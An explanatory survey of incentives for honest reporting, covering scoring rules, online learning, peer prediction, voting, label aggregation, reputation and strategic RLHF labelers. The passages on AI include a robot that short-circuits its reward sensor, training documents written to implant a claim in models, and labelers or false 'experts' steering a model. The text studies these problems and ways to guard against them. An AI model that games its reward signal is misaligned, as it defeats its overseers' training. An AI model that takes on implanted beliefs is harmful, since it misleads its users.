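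A tutor who dislikes risk may also move his report towards 50% to make his pay vary less. When Ertac and colleagues collected agents' beliefs, they avoided this problem by paying in chances of a fixed prize. An agent who stated 60% entered a lottery for the prize if its randomly drawn chance of winning was at least 60%, and otherwise had to earn the prize by passing the second round. Stating a true belief gives agents whichever option they think is more likely to win the prize, so they should report truthfully however they feel about risk.

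### Experts who want influence

A learner with no money to offer can still reward a source with attention. The farmer in the previous section gave each forecaster a weight and cut it after every mistake. A forecaster who wants to be listened to will choose his reports to influence those weights, and the regret guarantee applies only to his reports, which may differ from his beliefs.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers consider an algorithm that multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η|*p* − *r*|, where *r* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the linear score again, so an expert who thinks the chance is 0.49 will report 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen, their average belief is 0.745, but the learner hears 0 and 1 and sees a tie. The pollster ratings that the website FiveThirtyEight was then publishing relied mainly on the same kind of error. (It also considered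 whether pollsters had picked the winner.)

In this model, experts have a reason to be honest exactly when the weights follow a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a group of experts also can't raise its combined expected weight by lying together. But if the learner cares about the absolute error |*p* − *r*|, weights that encourage honesty don't match what it wants. An expert who always says 0.5 has an average error of 0.5, and so does one who alternates between 0 and 1 and is right half the time. Any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike must still give the first expert a higher weight.

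The table shows how large a learner's long-run losses can get under three arrangements, as a multiple of the best expert's losses. In all three, the learner makes definite yes-or-no predictions.

| Experts and weights | Learner's worst loss |
|---|---|
| Honest experts, standard weights | 2 times the best expert's |
| Selfish experts, weights from a proper "spherical" score | at most 3.41 times |
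| Selfish experts, standard weights | at least 4 times |

A no-regret learner who chooses at random, as the farmer did, can bring the figure for honest experts down to 1. For selfish experts, Roughgarden and Schrijvers bring the figure down to 2.62 and prove that no algorithm of the usual kind can reach 1.

If the learner uses quadratic loss, the standard weights are already a proper score, so the conflict disappears as long as each expert cares about his absolute weight. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue that an expert should instead care about his share of the total, because doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence.

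This brings back the incentive to lie. Suppose ten experts have equal weights. Nine report that an event is impossible, and the tenth thinks its chance is 0.5. If it happens, the other nine lose much of their weight, so whatever weight the tenth keeps is a bigger share of the total. He therefore cares more about scoring well in that case. If the largest possible loss halves an expert's weight, his best report is about 0.62, not 0.5. Meteorologists use skill scores, which measure a forecaster's average score relative to that of a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

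Freeman and colleagues' solution multiplies each expert's share by 1 − η*d*, where *d* is the expert's loss minus the group's weighted average loss. The shares always add up to 1 without rescaling, so an expert's next share is a linear function of his own loss, and he does best by reporting honestly. The regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*) for *K* experts and *T* rounds. With three forecasters and 10,000 nights, that is 210, compared with a limit of 74 for Hedge, but the 210 applies to the forecasters' real beliefs.

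The algorithm was tested on predictions of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest, with 267 games in each season. It did about as well as a standard algorithm that gives no incentive to report honestly, though worse than Hedge. The contestants had made their predictions for a public leaderboard, so the test compares how well the algorithms use a given set of reports, but can't show whether people would report more honestly under the new algorithm.

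The guarantee also covers only experts who care about their influence in the next round. An expert who looks further ahead may still gain by lying, though only negligibly in the examples Freeman and colleagues found. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, close this gap with an algorithm based on lotteries. For every past event, the learner draws a lottery that gives an expert better odds the lower his loss was, then follows the expert with the best overall result. An honest forecast gives an expert the best odds in each lottery, and so the best chance of being chosen in any later round. The proof assumes that experts regard the events as independent.

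The regret of this method grows roughly with √(*TK*) instead of √(*T* ln *K*), which makes it nearly five times as large with 100 experts, ignoring constants and other logarithms. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that something like this is unavoidable but have not proved it. Keeping experts honest also increases regret when the learner sees only the report of the expert she follows. According to *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), the worst-case regret of Freeman and colleagues' algorithm for that case grows at least on the order of *T*^(2/3), whatever its settings.

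### When nobody can check the answer

A learner who asks whether a meal was good never sees a true outcome to score the answer against. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed instead scoring each rater on how well their report predicts another rater's, a method called peer prediction.

Suppose 90% of restaurants are good. A diner has a good meal 80% of the time at a good restaurant and 30% of the time at a bad one. Someone who has had a bad meal should still put the chance that another diner had a good one at 66%, because the restaurant is probably good. After a good meal, the chance is 78%. If the organiser paid raters only for agreeing, the diner who had a bad meal would do best to say "good".

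Peer prediction treats each report as a forecast. The organiser converts "good" into a 78% chance that the next diner will say "good", converts "bad" into a 66% chance, and applies the quadratic score. For the unlucky diner, an honest "bad" has an expected score of 0.776 and a false "good" has 0.761, because they believe the chance is 66%. The difference is small, but the organiser can multiply the payments until raters gain enough to be honest and even to make an effort. In an earlier version, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balance the budget by charging each payment to someone other than the person whose report the rater is predicting.

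The organiser has to know the probabilities in the example, and the raters have to agree on them. A more serious objection is that honesty is a rater's best strategy only if the other raters are honest. If everyone says "good" without tasting the food, each rater scores 0.952, while honest raters average 0.815. Raters can therefore earn more, with less effort, by coordinating on an uninformative answer.

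In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix that uses several tasks. The reward is how often two raters agree about the same restaurant, minus how often their reports on different restaurants agree. Raters who always say "good" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest raters agree 67% of the time about the same restaurant and 62.5% of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.045. The organiser also no longer needs to know the probabilities.

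But raters can still coordinate on something irrelevant that varies from place to place. If half of all restaurants have white tablecloths, and every rater says "good" when they see them and "bad" otherwise, two raters will always agree about the same restaurant and agree half the time about different ones. They will earn 0.5, about eleven times the reward for honesty. Comparing raters only with one another can't rule this out, so the organiser would have to check some meals independently.

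*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes another method, in which each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores highly if it turns out to be more common than people collectively predicted. This relies on people reasonably treating their own experience as evidence about others. The unlucky diner thinks 34% of diners had a bad meal, while a lucky one thinks 22% did. The unlucky diner therefore expects the average prediction to be about 26%, and expects "bad" to be more common than that. So people do best to answer honestly even when they believe they are in the minority.

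With this method, the organiser doesn't need to know the probabilities, and respondents gain nothing by all saying "good" and predicting that everyone will. The method still assumes that respondents start from the same view of the world and differ only in what they have experienced. As with any scoring rule, someone who cares more about the restaurant's business than about their score will still lie.

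### Medians and votes

Raters sometimes care about the decision itself, and the learner cannot offer them payment. Suppose five people each say how long a report should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the learner takes the mean. Their ideal lengths are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so honest answers give 5. The last person can raise the result to 5.4 by saying 10. If everyone exaggerates like this, the answers settle at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The mean happens to be 5 again, but the learner can no longer tell a mild preference from a strong one.

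If the learner takes the median instead, the last person can't gain by exaggerating. The median is 5 whether they say 8 or 10, and they can only move it by saying something below 5, which moves it further from what they want. Nobody else can gain by misreporting either, so the median is strategyproof without any payments or checks on what people report.

Taking the median removes the incentive to lie only if each person likes a result less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Suppose five people are choosing the length of a report, and four of them say 2, 4, 6 and 8. The fifth would most like 9 but prefers 4 to 6. An honest answer of 9 makes the median 6, while a false answer of 1 makes it 4, so the fifth person gains by lying.

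No rule for combining people's preferences can remove the incentive to misreport in general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules that always pick one winner from people's rankings, let them rank the options in any order, and could pick at least three of the options. Under any such rule, either the same person's favourite always wins or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

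Suppose seven people choose between drafts A, B and C, each votes for one, and ties go to the earlier letter. Three favour A, three favour B, and the last prefers C, then B, then A. If the last person votes honestly, A wins the tie, but if they vote for B, B wins and they get their second choice instead of their last. The same theorem limits anyone combining people's rankings of a language model's answers.

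A learner can avoid the theorem only by giving up one of its conditions. With two options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof. Taking the median works when people can hold only certain rankings. Payments also rely on limiting preferences, since the organiser can assume that everyone prefers more money to less, as the client did when hiring contractors. The learner can also pick one person at random and follow their choice, which gives nobody a reason to lie but ignores what everyone else wants.

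Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that an opportunity to gain by voting dishonestly must exist somewhere, but not that it comes up often or that people will notice it. The lone supporter of C had to know that the other six were evenly split. If A had been ahead by two votes, switching to B would have changed nothing.

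## How can a learner find out which sources to trust?

A learner who can't pay for accuracy or choose the voting rule can still try to work out which sources to believe. If it eventually sees the truth, it can compare the sources' past reports with it. Often it never does, and it can then start from how often the sources agree with one another.

### Agreement without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true answers from several conflicting records of them. A simple version needs only three sources. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each label the same large set of photographs "cat" or "dog", and nobody has an answer key. Each of them is as accurate on cats as on dogs, and their mistakes are independent. If Ann is right with probability *a* and Ben with probability *b*, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

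*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The calculation is easier using each labeler's edge over guessing, 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is never wrong. For any two labelers, the product of their edges is twice their rate of agreement, minus 1.

| Pair | How often they agree | Product of their edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ann and Cara | 66% | 0.32 |
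| Ben and Cara | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last gives the square of Ann's edge, 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time. Ben's edge is 0.48/0.8, or 0.6, and Cara's is 0.32/0.8, or 0.4, so Ben is right 80% of the time and Cara 70%.

The learner now knows how much each vote is worth. If Ben and Cara both disagree with Ann, and cats and dogs are equally common, the odds are 9.3 to 9 in favour of Ben and Cara. A learner should side with them, but only just. (In this example the weights add nothing to a simple majority vote, which is right 90.2% of the time, hardly more often than Ann alone.)

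With more labelers and more possible labels, a computer estimates the accuracies in repeated rounds. *DAiSEE* (2016), which presents video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, describes the procedure. The program guesses the correct label for each clip, works out each labeler's error rates as if those guesses were right, and uses the error rates to improve the guesses. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule. According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), the result is only locally optimal, so a bad first guess can lead to a bad final answer.

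The full method estimates a confusion matrix for every labeler. On a four-level scale, that means twelve numbers per person instead of one, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that such a flexible model often overfits small datasets. The paper also notes that the one-number version is equivalent to the random label noise that Angluin and Laird studied. The one-number version therefore describes careless labelers better than strategic ones.

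### Colluders and lying majorities

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states the method's key assumption, which is that labelers' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose Ben and Cara violate this assumption by agreeing on an answer for every photograph, and their answer is right 60% of the time. Ann is still right 90% of the time. She now agrees with each of them on 58% of photographs, while they always agree with each other.

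The product of the edges is 0.16 for each pair that includes Ann and 1 for Ben and Cara. The same arithmetic gives Ann, the only good labeler, an accuracy of 58% and the other two 100%, so the learner would ignore Ann.

A majority vote would fail here too, since Ben and Cara outnumber Ann. But *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) warns that Dawid and Skene's method is more sensitive to wrong assumptions than majority voting is. For example, if three honest labelers are each right 70% of the time and two others both report the same coin toss for each item, the best-fitting accuracies are 100% for the pair and 50% for the other three, so the learner recovers only the coin tosses. A majority vote among the five would still be right about 66% of the time.

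The learner can also be unable to tell how accurate honest and independent labelers are. The square root of 0.64 is either 0.8 or −0.8, so Ann, Ben and Cara would agree exactly as often as they do in the table if they were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. As with the lottery source that might always lie or never lie, the learner can't tell from further reports which case is real.

The learner can assume that most labelers are better than chance, or it can verify a few answers. If Ann's label on one checked photograph is right, the odds are 9 to 1 that she is the accurate Ann rather than the inaccurate one. A second correct label raises the odds to 81 to 1. The learner has to check photographs that Ann can't identify beforehand, because a liar who knew which ones would be checked could label those correctly.

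### Reports from somewhere else

A program that learns by trial and reward has only one source of feedback, its reward signal, and may have nothing to compare that signal with. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

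Suppose the robot reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either both readings are right or both are reversed, and the robot observes the same thing in both cases. Over 1,000 steps, a robot that spends *s* steps in the shower earns *s* if the readings are right and 1,000 − *s* if they are reversed. Whatever it does, in one of the two cases it earns at least 500 less than it could have. Everitt and colleagues generalise this result, proving that if any pattern of false readings is possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

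A robot can do badly even when few readings are false. Everitt and colleagues also construct an environment where at most two places give false readings, good places are plentiful, and the robot can move freely and stay wherever it likes. With ten places to choose from, it can still lose 0.9 of a possible 1 on every step, forever, even if it treats readings only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. After visiting every place, it settles on the one whose reading best suggests a high reward, but in one of the worlds it can't rule out, that reading is false.

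Everitt and colleagues trace this to each place being "self-observing". The robot learns what the shower is worth only while it is in the shower, so it never gets evidence against an inflated reading there. They propose letting the robot receive reports about places other than the one it is in. It could watch where an expert chooses to go, hear stories about other situations, or get an occasional careful evaluation from a person.

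In the shower and kitchen example, suppose the robot knows that at most one of the rooms distorts what it reads there. If it can read only the value of the room it is in, and it gets 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, three possibilities remain: the shower is the better room, both are worth 0, or both are worth 1. If it can read the value of both rooms from each room, and it gets 1 for the shower and 0 for the kitchen in both places, the readings must be right, because any other answer would require both rooms to distort.

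Two observation points were enough there only because they agreed. In general, if at most *q* places distort observations, the robot can learn the truth about a place by observing it from more than 2*q* places, or from a single place it knows to be safe. If at most two places distort, five are enough, since at least three of the five readings must be right. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this works even if the distorting places all give the same false reading.

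This depends on the limit on *q*, though, which is easier to justify for sensors than for people. A short circuit in the shower doesn't affect readings in the kitchen, but teachers at the same school may all have a reason to praise a pupil's work. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without such a limit, the learner again faces the puzzle of the lying majority.

They also consider a robot that can't cross-check its readings. If good places far outnumber bad ones, it can choose at random among the places with high readings instead of going to the one with the highest. If at most two of 100 high readings are false, it would pick a bad place no more than 2% of the time.

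### Honest until it matters

A learner who does see outcomes can keep a record of how often each source was right. This record is excellent evidence about a source that lies at random, but much weaker evidence about one that can choose when to lie. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone who has to decide whether to trust a person with unknown motives. A source becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then benefits from using that credibility to deceive.

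Suppose an adviser gives an investor ten small tips, worth £10 each, and then a large one worth £1,000. A true tip earns the investor its value, but if he follows a false one, he loses that amount to the adviser. He finds out immediately whether each tip was true, and he ignores the adviser forever after a single lie. At the start, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is a friend, who always tells the truth. The table shows how ten true small tips should change his opinion, depending on who else the adviser might be.

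| The alternative to a friend | Odds that the adviser is a friend after ten true tips |
|---|---|
| Someone who lies at random half the time | 1,024 to 1 |
| Someone who lies at random one time in ten | 2.9 to 1 |
| Someone who is saving a lie for the large tip | 1 to 1 |

A self-interested adviser could make £10 by lying about the first small tip, but he would lose the investor and the chance to make £1,000 by lying about the large one. A patient cheat will therefore give ten true tips first, just as a friend would, so the investor learns nothing from them about which one he is dealing with. He should expect to break even on the large tip. If he assumed instead that a cheat lies at random half the time, he would expect to gain about £999.

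A record is still evidence of competence, since the adviser must have known the answers to give ten true tips. It is also better evidence of motives if the adviser can't tell which matters are large, because a dishonest adviser then has no safe time to be honest and no obvious time to start lying.

Sobel's theory also gives a reason for long relationships without binding contracts. If honest advice earns an adviser £50 a month, a lie worth £1,000 doesn't pay as long as he expects more than twenty further months of business, but he may lie when he is about to retire. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small amount of uncertainty about someone's payoffs can make building a reputation worthwhile, even in a game with a known end.

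### How people judge advisers

People seem to learn how reliable an adviser is partly the way they learn about rewards, by correcting their expectations after each error. Brain scans show similar signals for the two kinds of learning in neighbouring parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that rats needed in order to exploit a hidden pattern. When people choose, another region combines what they have learned about the rewards and about the adviser.

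In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, participants predicted the outcome of a lottery using both an adviser's suggestions and their own experience of the cards. They relied more on whichever source was more precise. They bet more points when the adviser seemed stable, and followed the advice less often when it became volatile.

*Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* describes an experiment in which some advisers switched between helping and misleading players to maximise their own winnings. Players facing these advisers used their estimate of how changeable the adviser was to predict whether the next piece of advice would be accurate. This would help against an adviser who switches often enough for players to notice, but would do little against Sobel's adviser, who switches once. The researchers acknowledge that their model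 tracks only the effects of the advisers' strategies and leaves out players' reasoning about what the adviser thinks they will do.

Other evidence suggests that people can rely more on one source than another while tracking its changes less closely. *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* reports that participants on average relied more on an adviser than on the cards. Yet their sense of how fast things were changing affected their learning less for the adviser (0.46 on the model's scale) than for the cards (0.62).

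Advice can also affect how people see the evidence they need to check it. Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, found that one piece of advice, given before people started learning, influenced their choices for a long time afterwards. The best explanation was that people valued outcomes more highly when they came from the recommended option. For example, if a reward is worth 1, no reward is worth 0, and every outcome feels 0.1 better, an option that gives a reward half the time seems as good as one that gives it 60% of the time. In simulations, valuing outcomes this way earned more than only starting with a higher expectation of the recommended option, so it may be sensible when advice is usually good. If the adviser were dishonest, it would make people slower to discover that the advice was bad.

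#### Vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. A reliable informant has to be both competent and benevolent. Sperber and colleagues consider benevolence the greater problem, because other people are mistaken about as often as we are, but their interests rarely match ours exactly.

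Some philosophers and psychologists think people believe what they hear by default. In the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's experiments, participants read statements supposedly about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. Those distracted during the verdict tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

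"Epistemic Vigilance" compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also watch where the strangers are going, mostly without noticing. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate and who seem kind, and by four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

A serious difficulty for this account is that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour. Sperber and colleagues review evidence that this is hard even for trained observers, and even when the liars are three years old. People also judge whether a face looks trustworthy after seeing it for a tenth of a second, and largely keep that judgement when given more time, but such judgements would not protect them from a practised cheat.

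The philosopher Kourken Michaelian challenged the account's basic claims. Sperber (2013) replied, in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, that hearers' vigilance largely explains speakers' honesty. That could be true even if hearers catch few lies, just as ticket inspectors can deter fare-dodgers they rarely catch. But the claim is hard to test, because lying would also be rare if most speakers had no reason to lie. An experimenter would have to vary how closely hearers check and see whether speakers change what they say. The vigilance that matters here would consist more of comparing reports with other evidence and asking what the speaker has to gain than of watching faces.

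### Language models and their sources

A language model learns from text by many authors, some much more reliable than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a model can learn during training which sources are more reliable, and then learn more from those sources. They used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with meaningless aliases.

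In the first stage, the model trained on questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions saying which person each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might say that an alias meant Socrates when the answers about that alias were false of Socrates. In the second stage, the model trained on new definitions with the same two tags and no questions. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases.

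The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned. Among the model sizes tested, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size.

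When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this difference, but it disappeared when they trained the model on both stages together. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag.

In another version, the good tag usually marked true definitions and the bad tag usually marked false ones. When the tags were fairly reliable, the model learned false definitions with the good tag better than true definitions with the bad tag. A source with a good record could exploit this, much as Sobel's adviser does.

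Ordinary text doesn't come with random tags that perfectly predict whether it is true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on documents written to implant a particular claim. The researchers edited these documents to cite real people and institutions, fictional ones, or none that a reader would recognise, but this had no strong effect on how far the models believed the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. So models may be able to learn which sources to trust when training makes the distinction useful, without relying much on the names a human reader would look for.

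#### Weighing a speaker's motives

A model can also judge a source while reading a prompt, without further training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, began with a two-player game, using two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in a picture. The second player's picture was harder but had the same answer. This player could revise its guess after seeing either advice from the first player or the first player's own answer, which it had "spied".

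Both models moved less towards advice than towards an answer they had spied on, as people do. They also moved less when the players were competing than when they were cooperating. But telling them to reason step by step made them more trusting. They then moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player in three of four cases, compared with 34% to 37% for people.

The next experiment used a formula for how a speaker with mixed motives weighs what to recommend:

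speaker's reward = λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's own gain)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (completely selfish) to 1 (completely altruistic). Suppose a bad product would cost the listener 1 and earn the speaker a commission of 0.5. The speaker prefers to recommend it whenever λ is below one third. With a commission of 2, that threshold rises to two thirds, so the listener would need to know that the speaker was much more benevolent before believing the same recommendation.

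Wu and colleagues gave models recommendations from 16 speakers, one for each combination of four levels of closeness to the listener and four incentives, in settings from finance, real estate and medicine. For models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, the influence of each recommendation had a correlation above 0.9 with its influence on people and above 0.78 with the formula's predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. Reasoning models matched the formula less closely, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.72.

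These prompts stated who the speaker was and what they stood to gain. When Wu and colleagues gave models 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, for products such as NordVPN, the correlations with the formula fell below 0.2. The surrounding detail seems to have distracted the models from the sponsorship. Prompting them to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped considerably, which suggests they could use this information but often failed to look for it.

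*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) examines a cruder cue, the label on an answer. Models revised their choices more when the prompt attributed an answer to human experts than to other language models, including on questions of moral judgement. The experimenters randomly chose whether each attributed answer was correct, so the label "expert" carried no information about accuracy in this test. Someone could therefore influence such a model by claiming to be an expert.

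The paper notes that its models were given no history for any source. Its results therefore can't show whether a model would stop believing an "expert" who kept being wrong, or whether it would be cautious about one who had always been right but now had something to gain.

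## What happens when the people who rate a language model's answers rate strategically?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers it towards answers that human labelers rate highly. The labelers may have their own ideas about how the model should behave. If they know that their ratings will shape the model, they can choose ratings for their effect instead of reporting their honest opinions.

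### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model that can already answer questions passably, and then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeler picks the better one. Labelers do this for many prompts.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that its scores account for the labelers' choices as well as possible.
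3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

The second step normally relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a labeler picks A is

*e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

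The chance that a labeler picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the labeler picks A half the time. If A scores 1 higher, this rises to 73%, and if A scores 2 higher, to 88%. Fitting the reward model reverses the calculation, so if labelers pick A 88% of the time, A's score should be about 2 higher than B's.

The RLHF formula assumes honesty because it treats each choice as a noisy reading of a true preference. It allows for mistakes, especially when two answers are about equally good, but assumes that they don't depend on what the developer will do with the choices. The formula also treats consistency as a sign of strong preference. Nobody asks labelers how much better one answer is than the other, so a labeler can exaggerate a preference just by picking the same kind of answer every time.

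### One labeler against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses labelers who care about how the finished model behaves. Each of *k* labelers compares a fixed set of answers. A labeler values each answer by a weighted sum of its features, and the weights differ from person to person. An honest labeler follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their true weights, while a strategic one chooses as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximize the labelers' average satisfaction.

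Suppose one labeler cares only about concision and another only about friendliness. The model could learn a balanced style, which scores 0.5 on both, or a curt style, which scores 0.75 on concision and 0 on friendliness. If both labelers are honest, the balanced style wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But the first labeler can rate as if she disliked friendliness as much as she likes concision. Her rating of the balanced style then drops to 0, so the curt style wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and she gets a more concise model.

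This misreport works against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a recent method designed to maximise the total satisfaction of labelers with different tastes. A similar one works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to do the best for the least satisfied labeler, so neither method is strategyproof. Ordinary RLHF isn't safe either. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that can also reward misreporting.

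A single strategic labeler can do far more harm by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. Suppose five people rate a travel chatbot. Four care only about accuracy, which each values at 2. The fifth owns a hotel and cares only about how often the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot could learn an accurate style that never mentions the hotel, or an inaccurate one that is full of emojis and mentions the hotel in one answer out of a hundred. The training method allows weights up to 10.

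| | Accurate style | Emoji style |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the other four labelers | 8 | 0 |
| True value to the hotel owner | 0 | 0.01 |
| Value according to the owner's false ratings | 0 | 10 |
| Total if everyone is honest | 8 | 0.01 |
| Total if the owner misreports | 8 | 10 |

The owner wouldn't gain by exaggerating his interest in the hotel, because even a weight of 10 on such rare mentions adds only 0.1. So he rates as if he loved emojis, almost always picking the answer with more of them. The other labelers have no opinion about emojis, so their choices don't offset his. The chatbot learns the emoji style, and the labelers' true total satisfaction falls from 8 to 0.01.

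Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same construction to prove that one labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. This depends on the other labelers having weak preferences. If each of the four valued accuracy at 6, their total of 24 would outweigh anything the owner could claim, even if he also rated as if he hated accuracy. A developer could also lower the maximum weight, but this would reduce the influence of honest labelers who feel strongly.

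### What a strategyproof method gives up

A strategyproof method, which removes every incentive to misreport, can produce a poor model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible satisfaction, where *k* is the number of labelers. With 20 labelers, the limit is 5%, and more data doesn't raise it.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a style of answer, and each voter becomes a labeler who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either always pick the same voter's favourite or always choose between the same two candidates.

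Suppose the method always follows the same one of five labelers, and that labeler's favourite style is everyone else's last choice, while their second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method achieves a total of about 1, although the labeler's second choice would give nearly 5. A method that only considers two styles can do even worse, because all five labelers may dislike both. Picking a labeler at random doesn't solve the problem either. If all five have different favourites but share a second choice, following any one of them gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 5.

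These are worst cases, and labelers with similar tastes would lose much less. But a developer who wants a better guarantee has to make assumptions about the labelers or the model.

### A cautious median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each labeler's weights separately and then taking the median for each feature. In the hotel example, the five weights on emojis are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the median is 0 and the owner's exaggeration has no effect. The median weight on accuracy is 2, so the chatbot learns the accurate style.

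The algorithm also allows for error in the estimates. For each labeler, it considers every set of weights that fits their ratings reasonably well. It scores each way the model could behave by the least favourable medians these weights allow, then picks the behaviour with the best score.

The result is only approximately strategyproof. With a limited number of comparisons, the algorithm may mistake a slight liking for a slight dislike, which can give a labeler a reason to misreport. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the most a labeler can gain is proportional to

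κ√(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The factor κ is smaller if the comparisons cover everything the model might learn to do. Ordinary guarantees need good coverage only of the best behaviour, but a false report could push the model towards any behaviour.

If labelers are honest, the loss in average satisfaction is at most on the order of √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. Doubling the number of labelers without increasing the second term requires four times as many comparisons from each labeler, or eight times as many in total.

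These guarantees require the developer to know the relevant features and the model to be able to combine them freely. Labelers can then say separately whether they want more or less of each feature, and they gain nothing by lying about one to influence another. The hotel example doesn't meet the second requirement, because the chatbot can't both be accurate and mention the hotel. The median happens to protect the other labelers in that example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

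The median can also fail to reflect a minority's strong preferences. Suppose 40% of labelers give plain language a weight of 10 and the others, who mildly dislike it, give it −1. The average is 3.4 but the median is −1, so the algorithm would steer the model away from plain language. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as labelers are added. That is reasonable if their weights are spread evenly around the average, but in this example adding labelers would not close the gap.

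### Weights and payments

Developers who collect ratings repeatedly can also give more weight to labelers who have been accurate. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) models labelers who report, for each pair of answers, the probability that the first is better. The developer later learns from customers which answer was better. After each round, the developer multiplies each labeler's weight by 1 minus a small constant times that labeler's average squared error. Squared error is the quadratic score from the earlier forecasting examples, so a labeler who wants a large weight should report honestly.

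Suppose a labeler always thinks the first answer has a 70% chance of being better. With five labelers and Hao and Duan's recommended constant, this labeler would have about three times as much weight after 100 rounds by honestly reporting 70% each time as by always reporting 100%.

Giving every labeler's report equal weight can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*. For example, if one labeler is always certain and right and another is always certain and wrong, their average is always 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25 a round, or 250 after 1,000 rounds, while the better labeler's is zero. With Hao and Duan's weights, regret grows only with the square root of *T*, as it does with Hedge.

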